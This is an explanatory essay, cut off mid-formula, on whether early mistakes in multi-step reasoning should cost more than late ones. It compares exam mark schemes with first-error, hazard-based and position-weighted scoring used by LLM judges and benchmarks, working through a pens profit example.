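# Error-position penalties: should early mistakes in multi-step reasoning cost more than late ones?

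## What does it mean to grade a solution by where it first goes wrong?

Anyone who grades a multi-step solution in mathematics or science has to turn a series of right and wrong steps into a single score. An error-position penalty makes that score depend on where the solution first goes wrong, so that a serious mistake near the start lowers it more than a similar mistake near the end. Examiners have always had to decide how much one mistake should affect the marks for the work that follows it. Developers of large language models (AI systems that generate text) now face the same question, because they grade written reasoning in bulk to compare and train models. The grader is often a *judge*, a language model instructed to label steps or score solutions, or a *process reward model*, a model trained specifically to score individual steps.

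Some of these graders already include a *first-error penalty*, a deduction whose size depends on which step goes wrong first. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) applies one to a benchmark of 150 mathematics problems. Whether such a deduction makes sense depends partly on the grade without it, which depends on choices a grader makes before considering the error's position.

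### Grading the answer and grading the steps

The easiest way to grade a solution is to check only the final answer. School examiners often do this. AQA's *GCSE Mathematics 8300/1F Foundation Tier Paper 1 Non-Calculator Mark scheme* (2024), the marking instructions for an exam that pupils in England usually take at sixteen, gives full marks to a correct response as a general principle when the question does not ask for working. Developers train language models in much the same way, with a reward of 1 if the answer matches the correct one and 0 if it doesn't.

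A single right-or-wrong grade on the final answer does not show which earlier steps were right. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *InT* that a wrong answer then counts against every step, including the correct ones, while a right answer reinforces every step, including those that contributed nothing. Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* that checking the answer does not identify the intermediate decision that caused the failure. The obvious alternative is to grade by steps, where the grader decides whether each step is right and combines the verdicts.

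The two methods can disagree in either direction. A solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning if it makes a lucky guess or two mistakes cancel. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of these, 130 had a right answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but an error in the reasoning. So about 16% of the solutions with right answers had faulty reasoning.

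The share was much larger for some older models. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts check solutions from open Qwen and Llama models. The experts found errors in 3.5% of the correct-answer solutions to grade-school problems but in 51.8% of those on the hardest, Olympiad-level set. Those models are long out of date, so the rates are historical. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues report a lower figure for late-2025 models, with 66 of 996 correct-answer solutions scoring 3 or less out of 10 for process. Their process score already includes the first-error penalty and a deduction for unusual length, so this figure is not a clean count of bad arguments.

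A solution can also be mostly right and still fail. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians label every step of 200 model-written solutions to recent competition problems. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were right from start to finish. An answer-style grade would give nearly all of that work zero, while a step-style grade would put it around the middle of the scale, and neither is obviously correct.

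### A shop, some pens and two mistakes

Suppose a shop buys 12 boxes of 20 pens at £8 a box. Fifteen pens are broken, and the shop sells the rest in packs of 5 at £3 a pack. What is its profit? The correct solution and two flawed ones are below, with the original mistake in bold.

| Step | Correct | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pens bought | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| 2. Good pens | 225 | **235** | 225 |
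| 3. Packs of 5 | 45 | 47 | 45 |
| 4. Revenue | £135 | £141 | £135 |
| 5. Cost | £96 | £96 | **£86** |
| 6. Profit | £39 | £45 | £49 |

A *step* is one unit of a written solution that a grader judges separately, and *N* is the number of steps, here 6. Where one step ends and the next begins is a choice, and it can affect the grade. A *step label* is 1 if the grader judges the step correct and 0 if wrong. The *first-error index*, *k*, is the number of the first wrong step. Counting from 1, Solution A has *k* = 2 and Solution B has *k* = 5. Some datasets, including *ProcessBench*, count from 0, so the same solutions would have *k* = 1 and *k* = 4 there.

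A solver may write something false and fix it two lines later, so the first false statement is not always the right place to set *k*. Yang and colleagues, in *InT*, use the narrower notion of a *critical error*, which they define in their instructions to the model that checks solutions. A critical error must be a factual error (their example is 2 + 3 = 6) or a logical fallacy that disrupts the current line of reasoning, and the solution must never recover from it. The checker therefore has to look ahead for a later step that corrects or disputes the claim. Both pen mistakes are critical errors, because each is an arithmetic mistake that affects the profit and neither solver goes back to fix it. If Solution A had continued "wait, 240 − 15 is 225" and redone the packs, it would have no critical error.

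Other graders leave out the second test. Yeadon and colleagues label the first false step whether or not it is the one most responsible for the final answer, because judging responsibility would require a second, less reliable decision. They don't count trying an approach and dropping it as an error, provided that everything the solver claims along the way is true. Under their rule, a repaired Solution A would still have *k* = 2. A penalty tied to *k* would therefore apply to it under their definition but not under the other, which matters a good deal when solvers correct themselves.

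The remaining term is *inherited error*, a step that is wrong only because it relies on an earlier mistake. In Solution A's step 3, the arithmetic is correct (235 ÷ 5 = 47), but the result is wrong because 235 is wrong. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) calls this an accumulation error and distinguishes it from a native error, a step that contains its own miscalculation or bad inference. To tell them apart, the paper links each step to its premises, the smallest set of earlier steps needed to verify it. A step that is valid in itself but has at least one wrong premise is an accumulation error.

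In the pens problem, step 2 depends on step 1, step 3 on step 2, step 4 on step 3, and step 6 on steps 4 and 5. Step 5 depends on no earlier step, because it calculates the cost as 12 × £8 and both numbers come from the question. In Solution A, the wrong pen count carries into steps 3, 4 and 6 but not step 5. In Solution B, the wrong cost carries only into step 6.

### Should an inherited error count as wrong?

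Under *follow-through labelling*, the grader marks only the step where a mistake originates as wrong, and gives credit for valid work built on it. This is normal practice in many exams, and AQA defines follow-through marks as marks for correct working after a mistake in an earlier step. In one question, pupils fill in a tree that splits 80 children and 40 adults into a left and a right branch. The left branch should have 75 people, 45 of them children, which leaves 75 − 45 = 30 adults. A pupil who wrongly puts 50 children on the left loses the mark for that entry, but still earns the next mark for 75 − 50 = 25 adults on the left, and another for 40 − 25 = 15 adults on the right. The teaching assistants in *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also rechecked later calculations with the student's own incorrect value, and typically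 gave full credit if the strategy from there on was right.

Under *strict labelling*, a step that inherits an earlier error is also marked wrong. Pandit and colleagues told their annotators to label this way and gave an example: if step 1 claims that 1 + 1 = 3, and step 2 adds 5 to get 8, both steps are labelled incorrect, even though the addition in step 2 is right. Their reason is that in competition mathematics a solution has to be correct throughout to earn full points.

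The disagreement between follow-through and strict marking seems to be about whether the later work still addresses the problem, rather than whether the student is a schoolchild or an Olympiad contestant. Dividing 235 by 5 exercises the same skill as dividing 225 by 5, so a marker can fairly credit it. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a student who sets up a graph between people and individual cupcakes, then applies Hall's theorem, a result about when every member of one group can be matched with a partner in another. The theorem is true, but the graph is the wrong one, so applying the theorem proves nothing about the question. The paper endorses a mark of zero and attributes the more generous marks to graders that add up rubric items one by one without accounting for the wrong graph.

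Many cases fall in between. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026), one solution contained an incorrect substitution. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated it as a minor numerical slip and gave 4 out of 5, with credit for the error carried forward. The human marker thought it invalidated both the field magnitude and the acceleration that followed, and gave 1 out of 5.

Strict grading tends to penalize one mistake several times. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) lists "double-penalizing a single flaw" among the failures of an automatic proof grader. One conceptual error made a solution miss several checkpoints and also triggered a general deduction for a major error, so a solution that made substantial progress could score 0 out of 7. A strict average with an added first-error penalty counts the same error more than once in much the same way.

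Other conventions fall between these two or outside them. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, marks a later step wrong if it uses an earlier error to advance the argument, but not if it merely restates where things stand. "So there are 235 pens to sell" would pass and "so there are 47 packs" would fail. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) reports a harsher convention in earlier methods for training process reward models, which assumed that everything after the first error was wrong. That assumption would fail Solution A's step 5, a correct sum unconnected to the slip. The paper's own rule fails a later step only if it builds on the error, and passes it if it corrects the error or starts a sound new approach. *ProcessBench* avoids the question by recording only the earliest error. If a solver finds *x* = 2 where *x* should be 3,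 the algebra that follows may be valid but use the wrong value, and *ProcessBench* treats the correctness of such steps as open to debate.

### What the pens score when position plays no part

Now take three rules that never consult *k*. All-or-nothing grading gives 1 to a flawless solution and 0 to any other. The other two average the step labels, so that the score is

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i$$

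where $v_i$ is the label of step *i*. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues use this average, multiplied by 10, as their base score before any deductions. The only difference between the two averages is the labelling convention.

| Rule | Labels for A | Labels for B | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | not used | not used | 0 | 0 |
| Average, follow-through | 1 0 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 0 1 | 5/6 | 5/6 |
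| Average, strict | 1 0 0 0 1 0 | 1 1 1 1 0 0 | 2/6 | 4/6 |

All-or-nothing grading and the follow-through average each give A and B equal scores, though the two methods' scores are far apart. The strict average gives B twice A's score, even though it has no explicit position penalty. The whole gap comes from later steps inheriting the original mistake. If an *N*-step solution contains one original mistake and *d* later steps rest on it directly or indirectly, the strict average is 1 − (1 + *d*)/*N*. For A, *d* is 3, and for B it is 1.

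An early mistake can spoil more steps than a late one. In a solution where each step depends on the one before, a mistake at step *k* makes every later step wrong, so *d* = *N* − *k* and the score is (*k* − 1)/*N*, which rises linearly as the mistake moves later. Strict labelling can therefore favour late errors even without an explicit penalty, and anyone adding one should first check which kind of labels they have.

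Strict labels track dependence, however, which is not quite the same as position. The cost doesn't depend on the other steps, so a solver could work it out first. Solution B would then go wrong at step 1 and Solution A at step 3. Each step would keep its label, so the strict scores would stay at 2/6 for A and 4/6 for B, and the earlier mistake would now get the better score. A penalty based only on *k* would reverse its ranking of the two solutions, although their mathematics is the same.

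In the original order, each solver makes one arithmetic error of exactly ten and carries out five other steps correctly. A's answer is off by £6 and B's by £10. Should A score less than B?

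## Why might an early mistake deserve a heavier penalty?

Solution A might deserve a lower mark than Solution B for at least four reasons, which are easily confused. The early mistake may do more *damage* because more of the later work depends on it. A solver who errs late may have shown more *ability* by reasoning correctly for longer. The first mistake may matter most for *diagnosis*, as the root cause of later errors. And a solution that starts well may be more *useful*, since someone can keep the opening and repair the rest.

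The grader would count something different for each reason. The table shows these counts for the pens problem, first with the steps in their original order and then with the cost calculated first, which doesn't change the mathematics.

| Reason | What to count | A | B | A, cost first | B, cost first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | later steps that inherit the mistake | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Ability | mistakes per step, up to the first one | 1 in 2 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 1 |
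| Diagnosis | original mistakes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Usefulness | correct steps before the first mistake | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Only damage favours B in both orders. Ability and usefulness favour A when the cost is at the front and B otherwise. Diagnosis favours neither.

### Damage depends on what the later steps use

Zheng and colleagues base their case on the damage early mistakes do to later steps. They object that existing methods usually judge each step separately, even though early mistakes "often propagate and dominate downstream reasoning".

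However, a mistake spreads only through later steps that use it, and the step number is only a proxy for that. B's wrong cost makes only the profit wrong, whether it comes at step 5 or step 1.

A grader who cares about damage could record directly which steps depend on which. Mukherjee and colleagues do this by linking each step of a solution to its premises, and call the result a premise-augmented reasoning chain, or PARC. A language model lists each step's premises, and these links form a graph. A model then checks each step's arithmetic in isolation and its logic against only those premises. A simple search through the graph then finds the errors inherited from earlier steps.

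The links also help judges find mistakes. Mukherjee and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 on four sets of mathematics problems, showing them either the whole solution so far or only the premises. The models classified steps more accurately with only the premises in 27 of the 28 comparisons, by 2 to 17 percentage points. GPT-4o's accuracy on grade-school problems, for example, rose from 68.5% to 79.8%. The exception was the smallest Llama model, which did worse on competition problems.

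Recognition of inherited errors showed some of the largest gains. On grade-school solutions with wrong answers, GPT-4o recognized 13% of inherited errors when it saw the whole solution and 45% with the premise links. The models tended to call steps correct, so a judge like this could produce something close to follow-through labels even when instructed to label strictly.

For short word problems, a step's number is a fair guide to how much depends on that step. The solutions in this data averaged 7.3 steps, and the longest path of dependence was about 6. The pens problem is similar, with a longest path through five of its six steps. Step number should be a worse guide for a proof with several separate cases, or for any solution with many side calculations.

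Wasiq, Tawseeq and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?*, show how much the difference can matter. Their grader, EngJudge, divides engineering solutions into eight stages, such as assumptions, choice of equations and algebra. Each stage gets a raw score out of 10, which EngJudge then scales down according to the scores of the stages it depends on:

$$\text{final score} = \text{raw score} \times \frac{\text{mean final score of the stages it depends on}}{10}$$

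Before other deductions, solutions from Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 7.19 without this scaling and 5.03 with it. The average fell to 4.29 when Wasiq and colleagues made each stage depend only on the one before it. They consider that too severe, because a small early mistake then lowers the score for parallel work that didn't use it, such as reading dimensions off a diagram.

The same formula works on the pens. Suppose each solver loses 2 points for the slip, which is EngJudge's smallest deduction, and a step that needs nothing earlier keeps its raw score. The averages over the six steps are:

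| Assumed dependence | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual graph, in either order | 8.83 | 9.50 |
| Simple chain, original order | 8.33 | 9.33 |
| Simple chain, cost first | 8.67 | 8.00 |

B stays ahead by the same margin under the actual graph, whatever order the solver writes the steps in, but moving one independent line puts A ahead under the chain.

The earliest stages also don't always decide the result. In the EngJudge data, raw scores for identifying the type of problem had almost no correlation with scores for the final answer (0.06), while scores for algebra, which comes much nearer the end, had a correlation of 0.69. Correlations can't show what a mistake causes, but we would expect a different pattern if the earliest mistakes did the most harm.

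Sometimes an early mistake does no damage. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* describes cases where a model tries a wrong approach, then starts again with a valid proof. Human graders mark the final argument, but the automatic grader counted all the attempts together and could give a score near zero to a solution whose final proof was completely correct.

### Does a longer correct run show more ability?

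Fu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *GeoLaux*, give a different reason: a model that errs earlier is less capable of accurate reasoning over many steps. Their benchmark has 2,186 geometry problems from Chinese high-school entrance exams, and its process score gives each step exponentially less weight than the one before. They also want the score to differ more between mistakes at steps 2 and 4 than between mistakes at steps 12 and 14.

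An early mistake may be a sign of a less reliable solver. If a solver is equally likely to make a mistake at every step, a first mistake at step *k* suggests a rate of roughly one mistake in *k* steps. Moving the first mistake from step 2 to step 4 cuts the estimate from 1/2 to 1/4, while moving it from step 12 to step 14 only cuts it from 1/12 to 1/14.

But that estimate leaves out everything after the first mistake. Suppose a solver gets each step wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the grader uses follow-through labels for all six steps. Solutions A and B each have one wrong step and five right ones, so the probability of each exact pattern is $p(1-p)^5$. The two are equally likely whatever *p* is, so the number of mistakes carries information about the solver but their position doesn't.

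Position matters only if one of those assumptions fails. Perhaps the grader can't learn anything from the later steps, as in the Olympiad proof about cupcakes, where everything after the wrong graph was about a different question. Keeping a long argument together may also be a separate skill that individual steps don't test. Or perhaps later steps are harder, so a mistake on an easy early step is a worse sign. But then the grader should weight steps by difficulty and treat equally easy steps the same wherever they appear.

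A single solution is also weak evidence of a solver's ability. A fairly reliable solver who gets 10% of steps wrong will still make a mistake in the first two steps 19% of the time. The ability argument therefore suits a benchmark average over many problems better than a mark on a single exam paper.

Fu and colleagues report that models without extended reasoning score much lower, and infer that these models tend to make mistakes earlier. But the score also falls when a model makes more mistakes, so a low score alone isn't enough to tell early mistakes from frequent ones.

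### Finding the root cause is not the same as charging more for it

Zheng and colleagues also want their method to locate the "earliest structural error that drives downstream failure". This is a good reason to report *k*, because a teacher who knows that Solution A went wrong at step 2 knows what to go over with the student.

An early mistake can cause later ones, but that isn't obviously a reason to deduct more when *k* is small. If the later errors are only symptoms, they shouldn't be penalized separately, and solutions A and B each have one root cause. This argument leads to follow-through labelling, which gives the two solutions equal scores.

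A fluid mechanics solution in the EngJudge paper shows why the diagnosis is still useful. The solver made a wrong assumption, which led to the wrong equation and then to wrong coefficients in an integration. The integration itself was coherent, but a plain average of the step scores would still have penalized it. A student who practised integration in response would have been working on the wrong thing.

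However, some later errors are new mistakes rather than symptoms of earlier ones. Among the 607 solutions that Mukherjee and colleagues collected, 764 wrong steps contained a mistake of their own and 741 only inherited one. Of these solutions, 404 had a wrong answer or a planted error. If the rest contained no mistakes, at least 360 of the 764 original mistakes came after another mistake, so about a third of the wrong steps after the first were new mistakes. A grader who stopped at the first error would have missed them. Another model did most of the labelling, and the solver was a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, so the proportion may be quite different for stronger solvers.

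### Keeping the opening and repairing the rest

The usefulness argument is that an early mistake leaves less correct work to build on. This makes more sense for language models, which write from left to right, than for exams, where nobody will finish the student's paper. If a system can find the first error, it can cut the solution there and have the model continue from what remains. The error's position then matters in its own right, because it determines the length of the *correct opening*, the unbroken run of correct steps that the system can keep. Solution B's correct opening is four steps long, and Solution A's is one.

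Someone who edits the solution in place would get a different answer. They would redo steps 2, 3, 4 and 6 in A, and steps 5 and 6 in B. If the cost came first, they would still redo only two lines of B, even though B would have no correct steps before its first error.

A long correct opening isn't necessarily valuable. A solver could spend four correct steps restating the question and then choose a hopeless method. Counting correct steps would rate that opening as highly as B's, even though B's leaves only two easy calculations.

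### How exam boards charge for a mistake

Exam boards have had to decide this in practice, and they usually deduct marks for a mistake only once, as in follow-through labelling. Cambridge International's *Science mark scheme terms for teachers* calls this *error carried forward*.

SQA's *Physics* (2022), a set of marking principles from the Scottish Qualifications Authority, gives an example in which a car of mass 450 kg accelerates uniformly from rest to 15 m/s in 9.0 seconds. Part (a) asks for the acceleration and part (b) for the unbalanced force, and each is worth three marks. The student writes 5.0 seconds instead of 9.0 and gets an acceleration of 3.0 m/s², which earns one mark for choosing the right formula. In part (b), the student multiplies 450 by 3.0 and gives a force of 1,400 newtons. The correct force is 750 newtons, but the student earns all three marks because the method is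 right and the wrong number came from part (a).

The total is 4 out of 6. If the student had instead found the acceleration correctly but used the wrong mass in part (b), the same rules would give three marks for part (a) and one for part (b). The total would again be 4, so the early mistake and the late one lose the same number of marks.

That holds between parts of a question, but not within a single part. In another example, a student has to find the kinetic energy of a 400 kg car that travels 500 m in 25 seconds, for five marks. The student must calculate the speed first and then the energy. A student who uses 20 seconds instead of 25 gets 2 out of 5, one mark for each formula, and nothing for either substitution or the final answer. A student who found the speed correctly but miscopied the mass in the second calculation would also get the mark for the first substitution, making 3 out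 of 5. The earlier slip loses one more mark because more of the marks depend on it, even though the mark scheme has no rule about position.

Other exam boards also make some marks depend on earlier ones. Under AQA's *Level 2 Certificate in Further Mathematics* (2024), students can earn a "dependent" method mark only if they have earned the method marks before it. Pearson Edexcel's *General Instructions for Marking* allow accuracy marks only where the student has earned the relevant method marks. A student who chooses a wrong method therefore tends to lose more marks than one who makes an arithmetic slip, wherever in the solution the error occurs.

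Penalizing a mistake only once can give students credit for work that nobody set, because the mistake may make the rest of the question easier. SQA's *Mathematics Marking Guidance* (2024) therefore requires the later work to be about as difficult as in the intended solution. If a copying error means there is no longer a quadratic equation to solve, the student can't earn the mark for solving one. Otherwise markers must keep marking after a mistake, even if the student shows a fundamental misunderstanding early on. SQA also describes its marking as positive, meaning that students accumulate marks for what they do correctly and never lose marks for errors, whereas a first-error penalty takes marks away.

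### A trivial slip early and a blunder late

A rival principle is to set the penalty by severity. Wasiq and colleagues use four levels of deduction from a stage's score: 2 points for a small rounding difference, 4 for a unit conversion error, 7 for a wrong boundary condition, and 10 for mistakes such as using Bernoulli's equation to find the pressure at the mouth of a jet that is already open to the atmosphere.

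Nine evaluators, all students, gave their opinions of this scale. Five called it well calibrated, two thought the deduction for minor errors was slightly too harsh, one wanted finer gradations, and one thought the penalties could be stricter. A bare majority of nine people is weak support for these particular numbers.

Two more solvers of the pens problem show how the principles differ. One makes a slip at step 1, writing 12 × 20 = 250, and does everything else correctly. The other gets five steps right, then adds the cost to the revenue and reports a profit of £231, which suggests they don't know what profit is.

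A penalty based only on *k* would be heaviest for the slip and lightest for the blunder. Examiners would penalize the blunder more. In SQA's standard three-mark physics question, an arithmetic error loses one mark, and applying a wrong principle loses all three. Averaged over the six steps, severity deductions alone give the slip 9.67 out of 10 and the blunder 8.33, which matches the examiners' ranking.

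However, the difference almost disappears once EngJudge's formula passes the deductions on to later steps. With the actual dependence graph, the early slip scores 8.50 and the late blunder still scores 8.33. If each step depended on the one before, the slip would score 8.00, lower than the blunder. In a chain like that, a 2-point slip at the first step lowers every step's score to 8, so it lowers the overall score by 2 points however long the solution is. A 10-point blunder at the last of *N* steps lowers it by only 10/*N*, so the slip is penalized more in any chain of more than five steps. This fits badly with EngJudge's description of minor errors, which mentions "negligible downstream effects".

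A grader could let only serious mistakes lower the marks for later steps, and carry slips forward without further penalty. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* describes something close to this for its proofs with planted errors. Flaws in fundamental parts, such as the number base used throughout the argument, carry heavier penalties and typically lead to losses on other criteria too. The penalties are heavier because those parts are fundamental, though they may well also come early.

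The grader then has to decide which mistakes are slips, and automatic graders are not very good at this. The proof grader that penalized abandoned attempts could also call a long stretch of later work unproven because of one mislabelled point, where human graders would have given high partial credit. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, the gap between model and human marks varied most from model to model on flawed electromagnetism solutions, where early numerical or substitution errors carry through the later steps.

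## How is the penalty calculated from the step number?

Published formulas differ a lot in how much more they penalize early mistakes than late ones. On a ten-point scale, Solution A (with the early mistake) scores half a point less than Solution B (with the late one) under one formula, and two points less under another.

Two of the formulas come from ReasoningMath-Plus, a benchmark by Zheng and colleagues that uses one for its human graders and the other for its automatic score. Another comes from GeoLaux, a geometry benchmark by Fu and colleagues.

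### A straight line from the first step to the last

Three annotators with degrees in mathematics or related fields marked the ReasoningMath-Plus solutions out of 10. A solution earns up to 7 points for covering the steps of a reference solution and 3 for the right answer. The annotators then deduct up to 1 point each for repetition, for lack of rigour, and for the first critical error. The first-error deduction is

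$$P = 1 - \frac{k-1}{N}$$

so a critical error at the first step costs a full point, and the cost falls by 1/*N* for each step that the solver gets through first. Solution A has *k* = 2 and loses 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. Solution B has *k* = 5 and loses 1 − 4/6 = 0.33. The instructions round these to 0.8 and 0.3. Even a mistake at the last step costs something, in this case 0.17.

Suppose the reference solution has the same six steps as the pens problem, and the annotators give credit for valid work after a mistake. Both solutions cover five of the six steps, which earns 5.8 points, and neither earns anything for the answer. After the penalty, A has 5.0 points and B has 5.5. The gap is less than half the value of one step (about 1.2 points), so position has only a small effect here.

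The instructions define *N* as the number of steps in the reference solution, while *k* seems to count steps in the model's solution, which may be longer. If the reference has 5 steps and the model first goes wrong at step 8 of 12, the formula gives a deduction of −0.4. The instructions keep every deduction between 0 and 1, so this would be raised to 0 and the solution would lose nothing for its error. A sensible annotator would probably count *k* in reference steps instead, but a program would need an explicit rule.

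A grading prompt in *Reasoning-Intensive Regression* (2025) scores a solution solely by (*k* − 1)/*N*, the fraction of its steps that come before the first error.

### Hazard: how often solutions go wrong at each step

ReasoningMath-Plus's automatic score is the Hazard-aware Chain-based Rule Score (HCRS). Its first-error penalty comes from data on where models go wrong. Zheng and colleagues summarize these data as a *hazard*, the probability that the first error occurs at a given step if none has occurred before.

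The idea comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event such as a death or a breakdown. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same definition to the step at which an AI agent first makes a claim that ends its run.

The table below follows 100 invented solutions. The *cumulative hazard*, *H*, is the sum of the hazards up to and including a given step.

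| Step | Still correct before this step | First error at this step | Hazard | Cumulative hazard *H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 90 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 81 | 27 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 54 | 18 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 36 | 12 | 0.33 | 1.20 |
| 6 and later | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 |

At step 3, 27 of the 81 solutions that are still correct go wrong, so the hazard is 27/81, or 0.33. The number of first errors then falls to 18 at step 4 and 12 at step 5, but the hazard stays the same because fewer solutions are left to go wrong. A step with many first errors therefore doesn't always have a high hazard. The cumulative hazard isn't a probability, since it can exceed 1, as it does here at step 5.

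The simplest assumption is a constant hazard, meaning that the chance of an error is the same at every step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) starts with this case, in which each of *N* steps is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, so the whole solution is right with probability $p^N$. With a hazard of 0.10, a six-step solution would be entirely right 53% of the time. The paper uses this only as a baseline, because the actual hazard can depend on the task and on what happened earlier in the run.

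### The HCRS formula

HCRS uses a judge, Gemini 3 Pro, to compare each step with the reference solution and label it 1 or 0. The base score is the average label multiplied by 10, and HCRS then makes two deductions from it.

One deduction is for length. If the reference has *L* steps and the solution has *N*, then

$$r = \frac{|N-L|}{L}, \qquad P_{\text{length}} = 4\,r\,e^{r}$$

HCRS multiplies this by 1.5 if the solution is shorter than the reference, and limits the deduction to 3 points. The median reference solution has five steps. Compared with a five-step reference, a six-step solution loses 1.0 point, a seven-step solution loses 2.4, and a solution with eight or more steps loses the full 3. Zheng and colleagues say that the reference isn't meant to prescribe how a model writes, but a model that writes eight short steps instead of five still loses almost a third of the marks.

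The other deduction is the first-error penalty:

$$P_{\text{hazard}} = 5\left(1 - \frac{H(k-1)}{H_{\max}}\right) \quad \text{if } k \le 25$$

A first error after step 25 carries no penalty. *H*(*k* − 1) is the cumulative hazard of the steps before the error, so an error at the first step always receives the full 5-point penalty. A separate 5-point cap has no effect because the expression in brackets never exceeds 1. The process score is the base score minus both deductions, with a minimum of zero.

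Unlike the linear rule, this formula uses the step number itself rather than the step number as a fraction of the total steps. It also counts any step that the judge labels wrong, whereas the human graders penalize only a critical error.

### What would HCRS deduct from A and B?

Zheng and colleagues publish their hazards only as a graph and don't define $H_{\max}$, so the penalty can't be calculated exactly. The natural reading is that $H_{\max}$ is the cumulative hazard at step 25. The table uses that reading to compare a made-up constant hazard with the hazards of the 100 invented solutions, where most of the risk is at steps 3 to 5.

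| Step of first error | 1 | 2 (Solution A) | 3 | 4 | 5 (Solution B) | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction, constant hazard | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Deduction, hazard mostly at steps 3–5 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0 |

With a constant hazard, the size of the hazard cancels out and the deduction is 5 × (1 − (*k* − 1)/25). A loses 4.8 points and B loses 4.2. A six-step solution with an error loses at least 4 points wherever the first error is, and up to 1 more depending on its position.

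A grader can impose such a penalty without basing it on position. *My FAULT* (2026), a method for training AI agents, assigns a penalty to each type of error and multiplies the penalty for the earliest confirmed error by 1.5, wherever it occurs. If A and B each had one mistake of the same type, they would get the same penalty.

The formula gives quite different penalties when the hazard is mostly at steps 3 to 5. A loses 4.6 points and B only 1.4, and a first error at step 6 carries no penalty. If the invented solutions had some risk left after step 5, a late error would still carry a small penalty. The penalty for an early mistake therefore depends on the shape of the hazard curve, and we can learn very little about it from the name "hazard penalty".

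The real hazard is probably not constant. In the solutions from all 14 models, first errors were most common at steps 3 to 5. With a constant hazard, they would be most common at step 1, because no solution has made an error before then.

### Does the hazard justify the penalty?

Zheng and colleagues take the peak at steps 3 to 5 as support for the claim that "initial logical divergences are the primary drivers of reasoning failure". I don't think the peak supports a claim this strong, because it shows how often models first go wrong at those steps, not how much harm those mistakes do. Steps 3 to 5 may not even be early, since the reference solutions average 4.65 steps and step 4 is close to the end of a solution that long.

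A different justification for the formula is that it gives more credit for getting through harder steps. Each correct step reduces the deduction in proportion to how often other solutions fail there. Getting through a step where a third of solutions fail is better evidence of ability than getting through one where hardly any do. But the formula ignores the mistake itself. In the second made-up case, a solver who gets through the hard steps and then makes an absurd blunder at step 6 loses nothing for it beyond the wrong label.

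The hazards also depend on which solvers and problems are in the sample. If half of the solvers have a 30% chance of a mistake at every step and the other half have a 5% chance, the combined hazard is about 0.18 at step 1 but 0.11 at step 5, because most of the weak solvers have already gone wrong by then. No individual solver's risk has changed. If a benchmark estimated its penalty from this mixture, adding more weak models would change the deductions for every other solver.

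Problem length also matters. *seqBench* (2025), a benchmark of puzzles with an adjustable number of required steps, recorded the step at which models first broke a rule. Models tended to make their first error earlier when the puzzle required more steps or included more distracting facts. A single penalty schedule for all problems therefore averages over problems with rather different risks of a first error at each step.

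### What HCRS found

Zheng and colleagues ran 14 models on the 150 problems in November and December 2025, producing 2,100 solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest process score, 4.89 out of 10, followed by Doubao-Seed-1.6 with 4.78 and Qwen3-Max with 4.69. The deductions for length and first errors totaled about 2.7 to 3.2 points. Zheng and colleagues don't report how much came from each, and since the length deduction alone can reach 3 points, the effect of position could be small.

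They also report an overall score that weights the process score at 70% and the final answer at 30%. The best model got 5.14 and the average was 4.36, while the highest score for answers alone was 5.8. They conclude that grading by answers overestimates how well models reason. But this comparison is unfair because the deductions can pull the process score well below the share of steps that were right.

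The same problem affects the 66 solutions, out of 996, that have correct answers but process scores of 3 or less, which the paper calls "lucky guesses". Suppose a model solves a problem in ten steps where the reference takes five, and makes one slip at step 2, which it fixes in the next line. Nine of its ten steps are right, so the base score is 9. HCRS deducts 3 points for length and, with a constant hazard, 4.8 for the slip, which leaves 1.2, below the "lucky guess" cutoff of 3. A human grader following the paper's instructions could give the same solution at least 9, because it covers every reference step, gets the answer right and contains no critical error. Some of the 66 may really be lucky guesses, but the score alone doesn't identify them.

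HCRS also separates the models more widely than a plain average does. The lowest-ranked model scored about 52% below the best under HCRS, but the gap was 23% (6.58 against 8.50) under the paper's process reward model, which averages step labels without deductions.

However, part of this increase is arithmetic. Subtracting 3 points from both 8.50 and 6.58 increases the relative gap from 23% to 35% without adding any information about either model. The rest could come from the position penalty, but the two scores also use different judges, and only the HCRS judge sees the reference steps.

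### Smaller weights for later steps

Fu and colleagues don't deduct anything for the first error. Instead, they give each step a weight that depends on its position and take a weighted average of all the labels. In a solution with *n* steps, the weight of step *i* is $e^{-i/n}$. With $v_i$ as the label, the raw score is

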